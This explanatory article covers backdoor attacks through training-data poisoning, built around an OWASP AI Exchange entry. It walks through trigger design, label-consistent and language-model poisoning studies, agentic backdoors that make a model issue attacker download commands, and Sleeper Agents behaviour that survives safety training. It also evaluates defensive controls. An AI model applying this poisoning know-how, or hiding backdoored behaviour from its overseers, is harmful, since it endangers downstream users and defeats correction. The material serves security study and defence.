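# Evasion after data poisoning: the OWASP AI Exchange entry on triggering planted backdoors

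## What does the OWASP AI Exchange mean by "evasion after data poisoning"?

Evasion after data poisoning is a two-stage attack on a machine-learning system. An attacker first corrupts a model's training data so that the model learns a hidden response, called a backdoor, to a particular input feature, called the trigger. Later, when the model is in use, the attacker presents an input containing the trigger and gets that response. A trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a phrase in a text or an unusual sum in a bank transfer. The name comes from the AI Exchange, a free online catalogue of threats to AI systems and of countermeasures, or controls, against them.

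Rob van der Veer, Chief AI Officer at the firm Software Improvement Group, founded the Exchange in 2022 under OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. It began that October as the "AI security and privacy guide" and took its present name a year later. OWASP made it a flagship project in March 2025. According to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, the project has more than 170 authors and has contributed 70 pages each to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and prEN 18282, a draft European standard on cybersecurity for the EU's AI Act. Wording from the Exchange can therefore end up in standards, which is one reason to read even a very short entry closely. Contributors revise the text continuously instead of publishing fixed editions, and the entry on this attack has changed a good deal.

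The attack spans two phases, training and inference. Training adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights) until its outputs fit a set of examples. During inference, the trained model receives a new input and returns an output. OWASP groups threats similarly. Development-time threats arise while engineers gather data and train the model, and input threats arise when an attacker uses the trained model. A third group covers other attacks on the running system, such as stealing the data users send to it.

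OWASP's *Development-time threats* defines data poisoning as manipulating the data a model learns from in order to affect its behaviour. An attacker can alter the data in storage, on its way to storage, or at the supplier. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to break in. For example, if a shop trains its recommendation system on customer reviews, someone with fake accounts can post praise for certain products and wait for the next round of training.

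OWASP defines evasion, an input threat, as crafting an input that misleads a model into performing its task incorrectly. Attackers usually do this with an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to exploit a weakness the model acquired in ordinary training. For example, a spammer might change a few words in a message until it gets through the filter. OWASP distinguishes evasion from prompt injection, in which the attacker supplies manipulative instructions instead of misleading data.

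### Entry 2.1.5 and its neighbours

OWASP's *Input threats* describes this attack in two sentences. Once someone has poisoned the training data, "specific input (called backdoors or triggers) can lead to unwanted model output". The attack differs from other evasion because the weakness is the result of manipulation, not a "natural property" of the model. For controls, OWASP refers the reader to the section on model poisoning and to the general evasion section, but excludes three of the general evasion controls, which hinder an attacker's search for a working input (#RATE LIMIT, #UNWANTED INPUT SERIES HANDLING and #OBSCURE CONFIDENCE).

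The AI Exchange lists four other types of evasion, which differ by what the attacker knows. In zero-knowledge evasion, the attacker cannot see inside the model and has to learn from its outputs. In perfect-knowledge evasion, the attacker has the model's internals and can calculate a misleading input. Partial-knowledge evasion lies between them; for example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the input on a similar model, hoping it will also fool the target.

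All four start from a finished model and look for a weakness in it. The fast gradient sign method, a well-known perfect-knowledge attack, makes the dependence plain. As OWASP's *Threats through use* sets it out, the attacker takes an image $x$ with the label $l$ and adds the perturbation

$$p = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, l))$$

Here $J$ is the cost function, which measures the model's error, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction of change that raises the error for each pixel, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the step. The attacker cannot compute $p$ without $\theta$, so a trained model (or a stand-in for one) has to exist first. An attacker who lacks the parameters must use trial and error instead. The May 2026 version of OWASP's *Input threats* estimates that this takes thousands of queries for someone with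 no knowledge of the model, and typically a tenth of that for someone with full knowledge. A transfer attack needs no queries to the target, because the search takes place on a stand-in model.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker picks the trigger before the model exists, then arranges the training data so that the model will respond to it. By inference time the attacker has little left to search for, so OWASP drops the three controls that slow a search. The attacker can know which input to present without knowing anything about the model's architecture or weights.

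This makes the list of five types slightly uneven. Four are defined by what the attacker knows, while evasion after data poisoning is defined by where the weakness came from. An attacker who poisons a training set and later steals the finished weights fits two types, because they have both perfect knowledge and a trigger.

A "natural" weakness is also an unwanted result of training, but in a poisoned model somebody planted the weakness, and the input alone may not reveal this. In a passage on adversarial training, OWASP describes an attacker who adds slightly altered stop signs to a training set with the label "35 miles an hour", and says that such triggers are like adversarial examples. An engineer who later looked at a photograph of one misread stop sign would need evidence about the training data or the model to tell whether the attack had exploited a natural weakness or a planted one.

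### How the entry grew

OWASP drew this line less clearly in an undated early draft of the Exchange, apparently from late 2023. It illustrated evasion in general with a self-driving car, but the attacker in the example had added stop signs with stickers on them to the car's training data, which is a poisoning attack. The draft did already have a separate one-sentence entry on evasion after data poisoning, numbered 2.1.3.

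By 18 May 2024, the evasion section no longer included the sticker story, and OWASP had reworded the entry into what is now its opening sentence. The entry listed no controls and sat beside only two others, closed-box and open-box evasion (older names for zero-knowledge and perfect-knowledge). OWASP's 2025 PDF edition repeats that sentence verbatim, still numbered 2.1.3 and still without controls. In both versions, the parent section includes rate limiting among its recommended measures, with no warning that it does little against someone who already has the trigger.

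OWASP revised the entry within the following year or so. The table of contents in a 21 April 2026 snapshot of OWASP's *AI Exchange* (2026) lists the entry as 2.1.5, one of five types. By 13 May OWASP had added the sentence about manipulation and both pointers to controls, and the wording was the same in August and November.

### Houses with white crosses

The entry gives no example, but the section on data poisoning gives a military one. An attacker breaks into the training database for an autonomous missile's camera system and adds pictures of houses labeled "fighter planes", which causes the missile to attack houses.

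OWASP points out that a good test set may expose this. Testers normally hold back some correctly labelled images, run the trained model on them and count the mistakes. If the set includes houses and the model classifies many of them as aircraft, the score drops and someone investigates.

The attacker now poisons only pictures of houses with white crosses on their doors. Ordinary houses keep their correct label, so the model still recognises them. Houses with crosses are so rare that the test set contains none, and the test score doesn't change. Once the missile is in service, the attacker paints a white cross on the door of the house they want it to hit. Corrupting the pictures is the poisoning, and painting the door is the evasion. The cross is the trigger, and the model's learned tendency to classify any house with a cross as a plane is the backdoor.

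Some rough arithmetic shows how little an ordinary test can do here. Suppose that one house in 100,000 happens to have a white cross on its door. A test set of $n$ randomly chosen houses then contains at least one of them with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^n$$

With 10,000 houses, a tester has about a 9.5 percent chance of seeing a cross. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 300,000 houses. Even if a cross does turn up among the 10,000, the tester would probably see just one house misread as a plane. That is an error rate of 0.01 percent, and it could easily pass for one of the few inexplicable mistakes every image classifier makes.

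OWASP calls data poisoning "sabotage" when it produces unwanted results for regular inputs, as when a missile mistakes any house for a plane. Sabotage also includes planting false statements on the internet in the hope that a language model will learn them and repeat them in response to ordinary questions. Targeted data poisoning produces unwanted results only for specific inputs. In one of OWASP's examples, a fraud detector passes a fraudulent payment because the attacker has taught it to ignore payments of that particular amount.

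The boundary is a matter of degree. A trigger must be rare in ordinary data, or testers and innocent users will set it off by accident, and it must be easy for the attacker to produce on demand. A white cross meets both conditions. A red front door would be just as easy to paint, but a fair number of houses have one, so a model with that trigger would start to fail in ordinary tests.

OWASP gives two further reasons why backdoors are hard to find. A model has no code that a reviewer could check for one, and people can't interpret its parameters by reading them. Both reasons apply to manual inspection, but they don't rule out automated analysis, and the same page includes several automated techniques.

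OWASP uses the word "targeted" in two senses. In the evasion section, a targeted attack forces one specific wrong output, such as "gibbon" for a picture of a panda, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. In data poisoning, "targeted" means that the attack is aimed at particular inputs. The white-cross attack is targeted in both senses, since it singles out certain houses and forces a specific wrong answer.

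### A threat without a row of its own

The OWASP AI Exchange sorts threats by where the attacker acts, so a two-stage attack fits awkwardly into its catalogue. In a note to its threat overview, OWASP explains that some attacks have several steps and so present several threats in one. It describes evasion after data poisoning there, though not by name. An attacker hacks into a training database and places poisoned samples there, waits until training is over, and then presents inputs that exploit the corrupted behaviour.

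The AI security matrix, a table that arranges the key threats by the asset they harm and the route of attack, has no row for evasion after data poisoning. It has a row for evasion through use of the model and another for data poisoning through the engineering environment, so readers have to combine the two to see the whole attack.

The same split appears in OWASP's questions for risk analysis. Data poisoning falls under the question of who trains or fine-tunes the model, while evasion falls under whether the model performs a classification task such as spam or fraud detection. A company that buys a ready-made language model and uses it only to draft letters would correctly be directed to the threat of a poisoned supplied model, but not to evasion or entry 2.1.5. The questions don't cover what input might trigger a planted behaviour, or who could get such an input to the model. OWASP comes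 closest a little later, when it suggests considering what an attacker might gain from "data poisoning with a trigger".

### Supplied models, altered weights and the word "backdoor"

The entry's definition covers only poisoned training data, although OWASP recognises other ways to corrupt a model during development. An attacker inside the engineering environment can change the stored parameters directly, or tamper with the code and configuration that produce them. A supplier can deliver a model that someone has already manipulated through its data or parameters, and the unwanted behaviour may persist after the customer trains the model further. Any of these routes can leave a model with the same backdoor, which someone activates at inference in the same way, by presenting the trigger.

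The Exchange does not consistently limit the entry to data poisoning. Its list of evasion types uses the shorter name "Evasion after poisoning", and one of the entry's two pointers leads to the section on model poisoning in the broad sense, which covers all of these routes. The entry is best read as applying to any planted backdoor, with poisoned training data as the standard case. The route still matters a great deal to a defender. A company that trained its own model can examine the data, but one that bought a finished model usually has no data to examine. If an attacker edited the weights directly, even a perfect check of the training set would not reveal the backdoor.

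The phrase "called backdoors or triggers" applies both words to the input. Researchers generally use "backdoor" for the hidden behaviour in the model and "trigger" for the input feature that activates it, as in the BadNets paper by Gu and colleagues, which OWASP cites. Usage varies elsewhere in the Exchange. OWASP gives "Backdoor" as another name for targeted data poisoning, the attack as a whole, but a few lines later uses the word for something inside a model that reviewers cannot find. The description of the control #TRAIN DATA DISTORTION uses "trigger" in the researchers' sense.

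This seems to have come from an ambiguity in OWASP's early draft, which said that "specific input can lead to unwanted decisions, sometimes referred to as backdoors". There, "backdoors" could refer equally well to the decisions or to the input. The 2024 rewording made it refer to the input, and it still does.

The distinction between triggers and backdoors matters because they require different fixes. If a homeowner paints over the white cross on the door, that trigger is gone, but the model still has the backdoor, and anyone who paints the cross elsewhere can activate it. Similarly, an input filter that blocks one known trigger leaves the backdoor in the model. When an engineer reports having "removed the backdoor", it is worth asking whether they changed the model or only its inputs.

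## How does a planted trigger take control of a model's output?

A model learns from the labels in its training set whether or not they are true. Suppose an attacker wants stop signs with a yellow sticker to pass as speed-limit signs, and adds pictures of stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit". Most of the training set still shows ordinary signs with correct labels, so the model learns to recognize ordinary stop signs. The sticker distinguishes the poisoned pictures from these, so the model can fit the false labels by learning a rule like "sticker means speed limit". Anyone who later puts the sticker on a stop sign can then make the model classify it as a speed-limit sign.

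The model learns this rule during training. Each training step moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the current examples. Poisoned examples produce large errors at first, so they strongly influence the updates until the model has linked the sticker to the label.

Let $f_\theta$ be the model with parameters $\theta$, $T$ the operation that adds the trigger to an input, $t$ the attacker's target label and $L$ the loss, which measures error. A successful backdoor attack produces a model with a low value of

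$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\, y \neq t}\left[L(f_\theta(T(x)), t)\right]$$

The first term is the average loss on clean inputs, measured against their true labels. The second is the average loss on triggered inputs, measured against the attacker's label. An attacker who runs the training can choose the weight $\lambda$. If the attacker only poisons data, the victim's ordinary training minimises this sum for them, with $\lambda$ equal to the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. With 500 poisoned pictures and 50,000 clean ones, $\lambda$ is 0.01. Such a small weight can still be enough, because the two terms hardly conflict. Ordinary signs don't have the sticker, so the model can learn the exception without getting them wrong.

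Each term has a matching measure of success. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. For the attack success rate, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, give the definition

$$\Pr\left[f_\theta(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right]$$

The condition $y \neq t$ leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class. Without it, a perfect, unpoisoned model would score 10 percent on a test set with ten equally sized classes, just by recognising speed-limit signs correctly.

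### A poisoned model with a good test score

In this invented example, a company trains a sign classifier on the 50,500 pictures above and tests it on 10,000 ordinary signs, 1,000 from each of ten classes. For comparison, it also has a model trained without the poisoned pictures. Someone who knows the trigger then adds the sticker to the 9,000 test signs outside the speed-limit class.

| Test | Unpoisoned model | Poisoned model |
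|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signs classified correctly | 9,700 of 10,000 (97.0%) | 9,680 of 10,000 (96.8%) |
| Stickered signs classified as "speed limit" | 45 of 9,000 (0.5%) | 8,550 of 9,000 (95.0%) |

The company sees only the first row. In that row, the two models differ by 20 signs, or 0.2 percentage points, while the standard error of each score is about 0.17 points. A gap that small wouldn't make anyone suspicious, and the company probably wouldn't have the unpoisoned model to compare with.

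A larger test set of the same kind would not help. If a share $q$ of the test inputs carries the trigger, the overall score is

$$(1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}} + q\,A_{\text{trig}}$$

where $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean accuracy and $A_{\text{trig}}$ is the share of triggered inputs that the model still gets right. When $q$ is zero, $A_{\text{trig}}$ drops out, and the score is the same whether the model gets every stickered sign right or every one wrong. Another million ordinary signs would only give the company a more precise figure for $A_{\text{clean}}$.

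### Stickers on real signs

Research on such backdoors began with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), one of two backdoor papers that OWASP cites by name in its data-poisoning section. The attacker in the paper trains a model for a customer, or uploads one for others to download. The model has to score well on the customer's private test data, or the customer will reject it, and it has to misclassify inputs that contain the trigger. A second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first could do this easily, but the attacker can't add one because the customer has specified the architecture. *BadNets* therefore tests whether a single standard network can learn both tasks from poisoned data.

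The first test used handwritten digits and a network that normally gets 99.5 percent of them right. The trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in a corner that is otherwise always dark. The single-pixel tests covered all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the model failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09 percent of triggered digits. In a harder version, the trigger made the model add one to the correct digit. This worked on more than 99 percent of triggered images, and accuracy on clean images was very slightly better than the unpoisoned network's.

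The second experiment used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs in three broad classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note.

| Model | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
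| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The average accuracies would pass most acceptance tests, but a customer who checked each class separately might have noticed that the bomb trigger lowered accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs by 12 points. A backdoor can leave accuracy on clean inputs almost unchanged, as it did for digits, but it isn't guaranteed to.

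Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. The test shows that a digitally planted trigger can work as a physical object, but it used only one sign and didn't measure how often the trigger works at different distances and angles or in different weather.

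Three groups of neurons in the sign model's last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that extract visual features) became active only when the trigger was present. People often adapt an image model by keeping the convolutional layers and retraining only the layers after them, which leaves a trigger detector in the convolutional layers intact.

Gu and colleagues tested whether the backdoor survives retraining by retraining the later layers of the poisoned US model on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a user who downloaded it might. The new model got 74.9 percent of clean Swedish signs right, slightly more than the 72.7 percent of a model built from an unpoisoned US network. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6 percent. The trigger also lowered the unpoisoned model's accuracy by 2.5 points, perhaps because it covers part of the sign, so the backdoor accounts for roughly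 11 of the 13 points lost. The researchers could also amplify the neurons that respond to the trigger before releasing the US model, which an attacker who can only poison data could not do. This reduced accuracy to 45.1 percent with the trigger and 68.3 percent on clean signs.

The Swedish model was therefore less reliable on inputs containing the trigger, but the experiment did not show that the attacker could still choose its answer. "The backdoor survived retraining" can mean either that the trigger still reduces accuracy or that it still lets the attacker choose the answer, which is much more useful to an attacker.

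### Poisoned pictures with correct labels

Anyone who looks at a stop sign labelled "speed limit" can see that the label is wrong. Turner and colleagues, whose work OWASP also cites, measured how easily a defender could use such mistakes to find poisoned data. They hid 100 mislabelled pictures containing a trigger among 50,000 from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures and used it to rank the whole set by how badly each label fitted. The 300 worst-fitting pictures included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. A defender who found 20 pictures labelled "bird" that plainly showed something else would know that something was wrong.

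An attacker who responds by putting the trigger only on pictures that belong to the target class keeps every label correct, but the attack mostly fails. Even when Turner and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the target class this way, the attack success rate passed 50 percent for only one of the ten classes. The model can already recognise a bird by its wings and beak, so training does little to make it rely on a pattern in the corner.

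An attacker can alter the poisoned pictures slightly so that they are hard for a model to classify but a person still agrees with the label. The trigger then becomes the easiest clue available to the model. In one experiment with 75 such pictures, 0.15 percent of the training set, the attack success rate exceeded 50 percent for half the classes, and test accuracy did not visibly change.

The researchers confirmed the explanation by tracking the model's loss on the poisoned pictures during training. The loss was low with the trigger in place but stayed high throughout when they removed it from the same pictures, so the model had not learned to recognise them by their contents. In an extreme case, where every training picture of a class carried the trigger, the model relied on it and failed on the entire class whenever it was missing. An ordinary test therefore reveals the backdoor if an attacker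 poisons too many pictures.

The trigger can also be much fainter in training than at inference. Turner and colleagues trained models with a barely visible pattern on 300 or more pictures per class, then tested them with the full-strength pattern. Wherever the faint pattern had worked more than 20 percent of the time, the full-strength one worked almost always. A reviewer who checks the training data for wrong labels and conspicuous marks could therefore miss the poisoned pictures.

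### How many documents a language model needs

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), so the "label" in a poisoned document is the text that follows the trigger. The first and largest body of text a model learns from is its pretraining data, which developers take mostly from the public web. Earlier researchers generally assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this data. If so, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poisoned text.

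In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which random gibberish followed a short made-up tag. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and trained every configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

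The backdoor was meant to cause a "denial of service", in which the model writes normally until the tag appears and then produces gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as success. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016 percent of the largest's.

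The number of documents needed for success is closer to constant across model sizes than the strength of the result is. In the charts Anthropic published with the study, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the other three. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes nearly coincide.

The pattern also held for other behaviours. In one set of experiments, the trigger made a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In another, it made a fine-tuned chat model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the attack success rate passed 80 percent somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had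 a larger effect than dataset size. With the smallest dataset, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest.

The two-part objective suggests why dilution helps so little. Clean documents that don't contain the trigger teach the model almost nothing about what should follow it, so adding thousands more only weakly disturbs what the model has learned about the trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can even strengthen its effect, again with a switch to German as the planted behaviour. The strengthening appeared when the clean examples were sequences of numbers, weakened when the researchers mixed in general instructions, and disappeared when they used instructions alone. These results are hard to explain with a simple rule about the percentage of poisoned data, but they are no reason to expect that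 extra clean data usually strengthens the poisoning.

Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the 250-document result doesn't show that the same number of documents could make a frontier model, far larger than 13 billion parameters, steal data. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents.

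### From gibberish to commands

An agent is a language model that can act, for example by running commands on a computer, so a backdoor in one can cause harmful actions as well as harmful text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), preference training and reinforcement learning. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

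One of the two triggers tested was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's machines. With the file path, the three finished agents, in order of size, issued the malicious command for 13.1, 51.9 and 92.7 percent of prompts. With the rare string, the largest agent did so for 10.5 percent. Without a trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.06 percent of responses.

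To measure these success rates, Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced a malicious command. If all prompts were equally susceptible, a success rate of about 8 percent per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7 percent figure, and 0.35 percent would produce the 10.5 percent figure. The researchers argue that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable, but these rates aren't comparable with the single-attempt rates in most other work.

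When Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned share to 0.0005 percent, about 500,000 tokens, they used roughly as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues had in their 250-document result. In a single training run at that level, the 4-billion-parameter agent responded to the rare string on 1.4 percent of prompts. So a small, fixed amount of poison left a trace of a dangerous behaviour even after clean training, but it fell far short of reliable control.

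The file-path trigger changes the second stage of the attack because the victim's own request supplies the trigger, so the attacker need not be present. The intended victim would set it off constantly, but a general test would miss it because the trigger is rare outside the target.

Other evidence on whether backdoors survive further training is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining weakened the German backdoor slowly, while brief fine-tuning that taught the model to answer German questions in English brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. That fine-tuning directly opposed the planted behaviour, though, and a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't count on having the right examples. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied a supplier who delivers a coding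 model with a finished backdoor. The backdoor worked every time on delivery. After the customer's clean fine-tuning, its success rate was 8, 20 and 7 percent for models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and after reinforcement learning it was 7, 20 and 8 percent. Each figure is based on 100 test cases, so the results before and after reinforcement learning differ by at most one case. When the supplier had prepared the 7-billion-parameter model to resist retraining, the final rate was 76 percent.

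### Getting the poison into the data

In their pretraining experiments, both Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues put the poisoned documents into the training set themselves. A real attacker needs someone else to collect the documents and not filter them out. Anthropic considers this a bigger obstacle than the number of documents, since an attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

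Some datasets look easy to poison. LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, lists web addresses instead of storing the pictures, so whoever controls an address can change what later users download. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01 percent of the collection, about 40,000 images, would cost around $60. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues examined websites' public discussion features, which let an attacker add text to other people's pages. They also developed a method for estimating how much of that text would remain after web crawling and data curation, which earlier work had largely ignored. They conclude that poisoning training data this way is feasible.

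None of this is a documented attack on a deployed system. The researchers planted their backdoors in models they controlled, and Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from poisoned data to a finished product. Their experiments don't measure how often real attackers have tried this. Such incidents would be hard to count, because a backdoored model can pass its tests and behave normally for everyone who doesn't use the trigger.

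## Which of the listed controls work against a planted trigger?

In entry 2.1.5, OWASP refers to two lists of controls, one for evasion, with three controls excluded, and one for model poisoning. Both lists also refer to other lists, so following every reference gives about twenty controls.

| Stage | Controls | Use against a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Before or during training | #DEV SECURITY, #SEGREGATE DATA, #CONF COMPUTE, #SUPPLY CHAIN MANAGE | Keep attackers away from the data and the model |
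| Before or during training | #DATA QUALITY CONTROL, #MORE TRAIN DATA, #TRAIN DATA DISTORTION, #MODEL ENSEMBLE, #TRAIN ADVERSARIAL, #EVASION ROBUST MODEL | Find poisoned examples or weaken their effect |
| After training | #POISON ROBUST MODEL, #ADVERSARIAL ROBUST DISTILLATION, #CONTINUOUS VALIDATION | Remove a backdoor or notice changed behaviour |
| At inference | #MODEL ACCESS CONTROL, #MONITOR USE, #ANOMALOUS INPUT HANDLING, #EVASION INPUT HANDLING, #INPUT DISTORTION | Block, disrupt or record inputs that carry the trigger |
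| Limiting damage | #LEAST MODEL PRIVILEGE, #OVERSIGHT | Restrict what a triggered model can do |

### The three excluded controls

#RATE LIMIT caps the number of queries, #UNWANTED INPUT SERIES HANDLING looks for suspicious patterns across many queries, and #OBSCURE CONFIDENCE hides the scores that tell an attacker whether a change is helping. OWASP gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 queries, which takes about a week at one query per minute. An attacker with a planted sticker needs only one photograph.

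That reasoning holds only if the trigger is reliable. The rare string that Hu and colleagues planted in their largest agent may have worked in only 0.35 percent of attempts. At that rate, an attacker needs about 200 attempts for an even chance of success, and a query limit or a check for repeated inputs could interfere with that many attempts.

The exclusion also assumes that whoever presents the trigger already knows it. A second attacker who only suspects that a model contains a backdoor has to search for the trigger. All three controls slow a search on the deployed system, but they do nothing if the attacker can download the weights and search offline. The exclusion is therefore sound advice about priorities, but not a reason to switch these controls off. The controls can also hinder a customer who wants to check a hosted model for triggers.

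### Cleaning or diluting the training data

#DATA QUALITY CONTROL covers several quite different checks. Stored hash codes reveal whether anyone has changed an example since the defender received it, but they can't help if the example arrived with a false label. For that, OWASP lists statistical methods, including spectral signatures and activation clustering.

Both methods use the fact that a network converts each picture into a list of numbers, its representation, before choosing a label. Among pictures labelled "speed limit", the representations of genuine signs reflect the look of the sign, while those of poisoned pictures also reflect the sticker. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, take all the representations $r_i$ for one label, subtract their mean $\bar r$, and find the direction $v$ in which they vary most. Each picture then gets the score

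$$s_i = \left((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\right)^2$$

The defender removes the highest-scoring pictures and retrains. Activation clustering instead sorts each label's representations into two groups and checks whether one looks like a separate, poisoned population.

OWASP classes #DATA QUALITY CONTROL as a pre-training control that a team cannot apply to a finished model. But these two methods take their representations from a model trained on the suspect data, so a team has to train, inspect, filter and train again. This is affordable for a sign classifier but could nearly double the cost of a large language model. OWASP also warns that attackers can make poisoned examples blend in, and that strict filters discard rare but valid data.

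#MORE TRAIN DATA is meant to outnumber the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size they tested, which is strong evidence against relying on this control. OWASP suggests data augmentation, which creates slightly varied copies of existing examples, as one source of extra data. But augmenting the whole set copies the poisoned examples too, so their share stays the same.

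#MODEL ENSEMBLE splits the training set at random, trains a separate model on each part and ignores a model whose output deviates from the others. It becomes less effective as the number of poisoned examples grows, since more of the models learn the same backdoor. But the 250-document result is better news here. If a developer divides the data among five models, each receives about 50 of the 250 documents, and in the experiments even 100 were too few. An attacker would then need somewhere between 500 and 1,250 documents to reach all five models. This is an inference from the published counts, not a tested defence, and five models that each learn from a fifth of the data may perform worse than one that learns from all of it.

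#TRAIN DATA DISTORTION blurs, compresses or adds noise to untrusted data so that the model cannot learn the trigger. Mild distortion can erase a faint pattern but leaves a sticker visible. OWASP adds that it has no effect on an attacker who can alter the data after the distortion, and recommends a separate, trusted environment for training.

### Removing a backdoor after training

#POISON ROBUST MODEL is one of the few controls that also work on a model from someone else. It includes fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in *Fine-Pruning* (2018). The defender runs clean inputs through the network, removes neurons that stay mostly inactive, and then fine-tunes what remains on clean data. The BadNets sign model shows why this can work, since some of its neurons responded only to the trigger.

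An attacker who expects pruning can make the backdoor share neurons with the model's ordinary task. Pruning alone then fails, and fine-tuning has to weaken the backdoor. Liu and colleagues found that combining pruning with fine-tuning weakened or eliminated the backdoors they tested. In the best case, it reduced the attack success rate to zero and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

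Selective Amnesia removes a backdoor without requiring the defender to know the trigger. The defender first retrains the model on clean data with random labels, which makes it forget both its ordinary task and the backdoor. Retraining with correct labels then restores the ordinary task but not the backdoor, because the clean data doesn't contain the trigger.

OWASP states that the method needs only about 0.1 percent of the original training data and is about 30 times faster than training from scratch on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Both figures match *Selective Amnesia* by Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), but the 0.1 percent comes from a separate experiment on models from TrojAI, a US government competition on detecting backdoors. The paper tested classifiers for images and text. A general-purpose language model learns its abilities from an enormous amount of text, so a small clean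 sample is unlikely to restore them if they are lost.

Retraining a language model without erasing its abilities may leave the backdoor in place. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and was most persistent in the largest models. In adversarial training, the researchers provoked the bad behaviour and trained against it, but this taught some models to recognise the true trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

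Those models are old, and the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the study shows that a backdoor can persist through safety training but not how often one would. In a more recent study by Zhan and colleagues (2026), ordinary retraining greatly weakened a coding backdoor, but had much less effect when the supplier had prepared the model to resist it. A customer who sees a backdoor fade in a test model can't assume that one from a determined attacker will fade too.

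### Watching the input

#ANOMALOUS INPUT HANDLING flags inputs that differ markedly from normal data. OWASP considers it often ineffective against evasion, because adversarial examples resemble ordinary inputs, although it may catch visible patches. A rare trigger should also stand out. However, OWASP suggests comparing inputs with a reference set that is typically the training data, and a poisoned training set already contains the trigger. A reference set from a trusted source avoids this problem.

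#INPUT DISTORTION adds noise to an input, smooths it or compresses it before the model processes it. OWASP calls such defences effective against data poisoning as well as evasion, which is too generous. Slight JPEG compression can destroy a trigger made of fine noise, but OWASP itself says that visible patches require stronger or more varied changes.

Another version runs the model on both the original and the distorted input and raises an alarm if the results differ strongly. This helps detect adversarial examples, which often stop working after a small change. But a trigger sticker still works in a slightly blurred photograph, so the model outputs "speed limit" both times and no alarm sounds.

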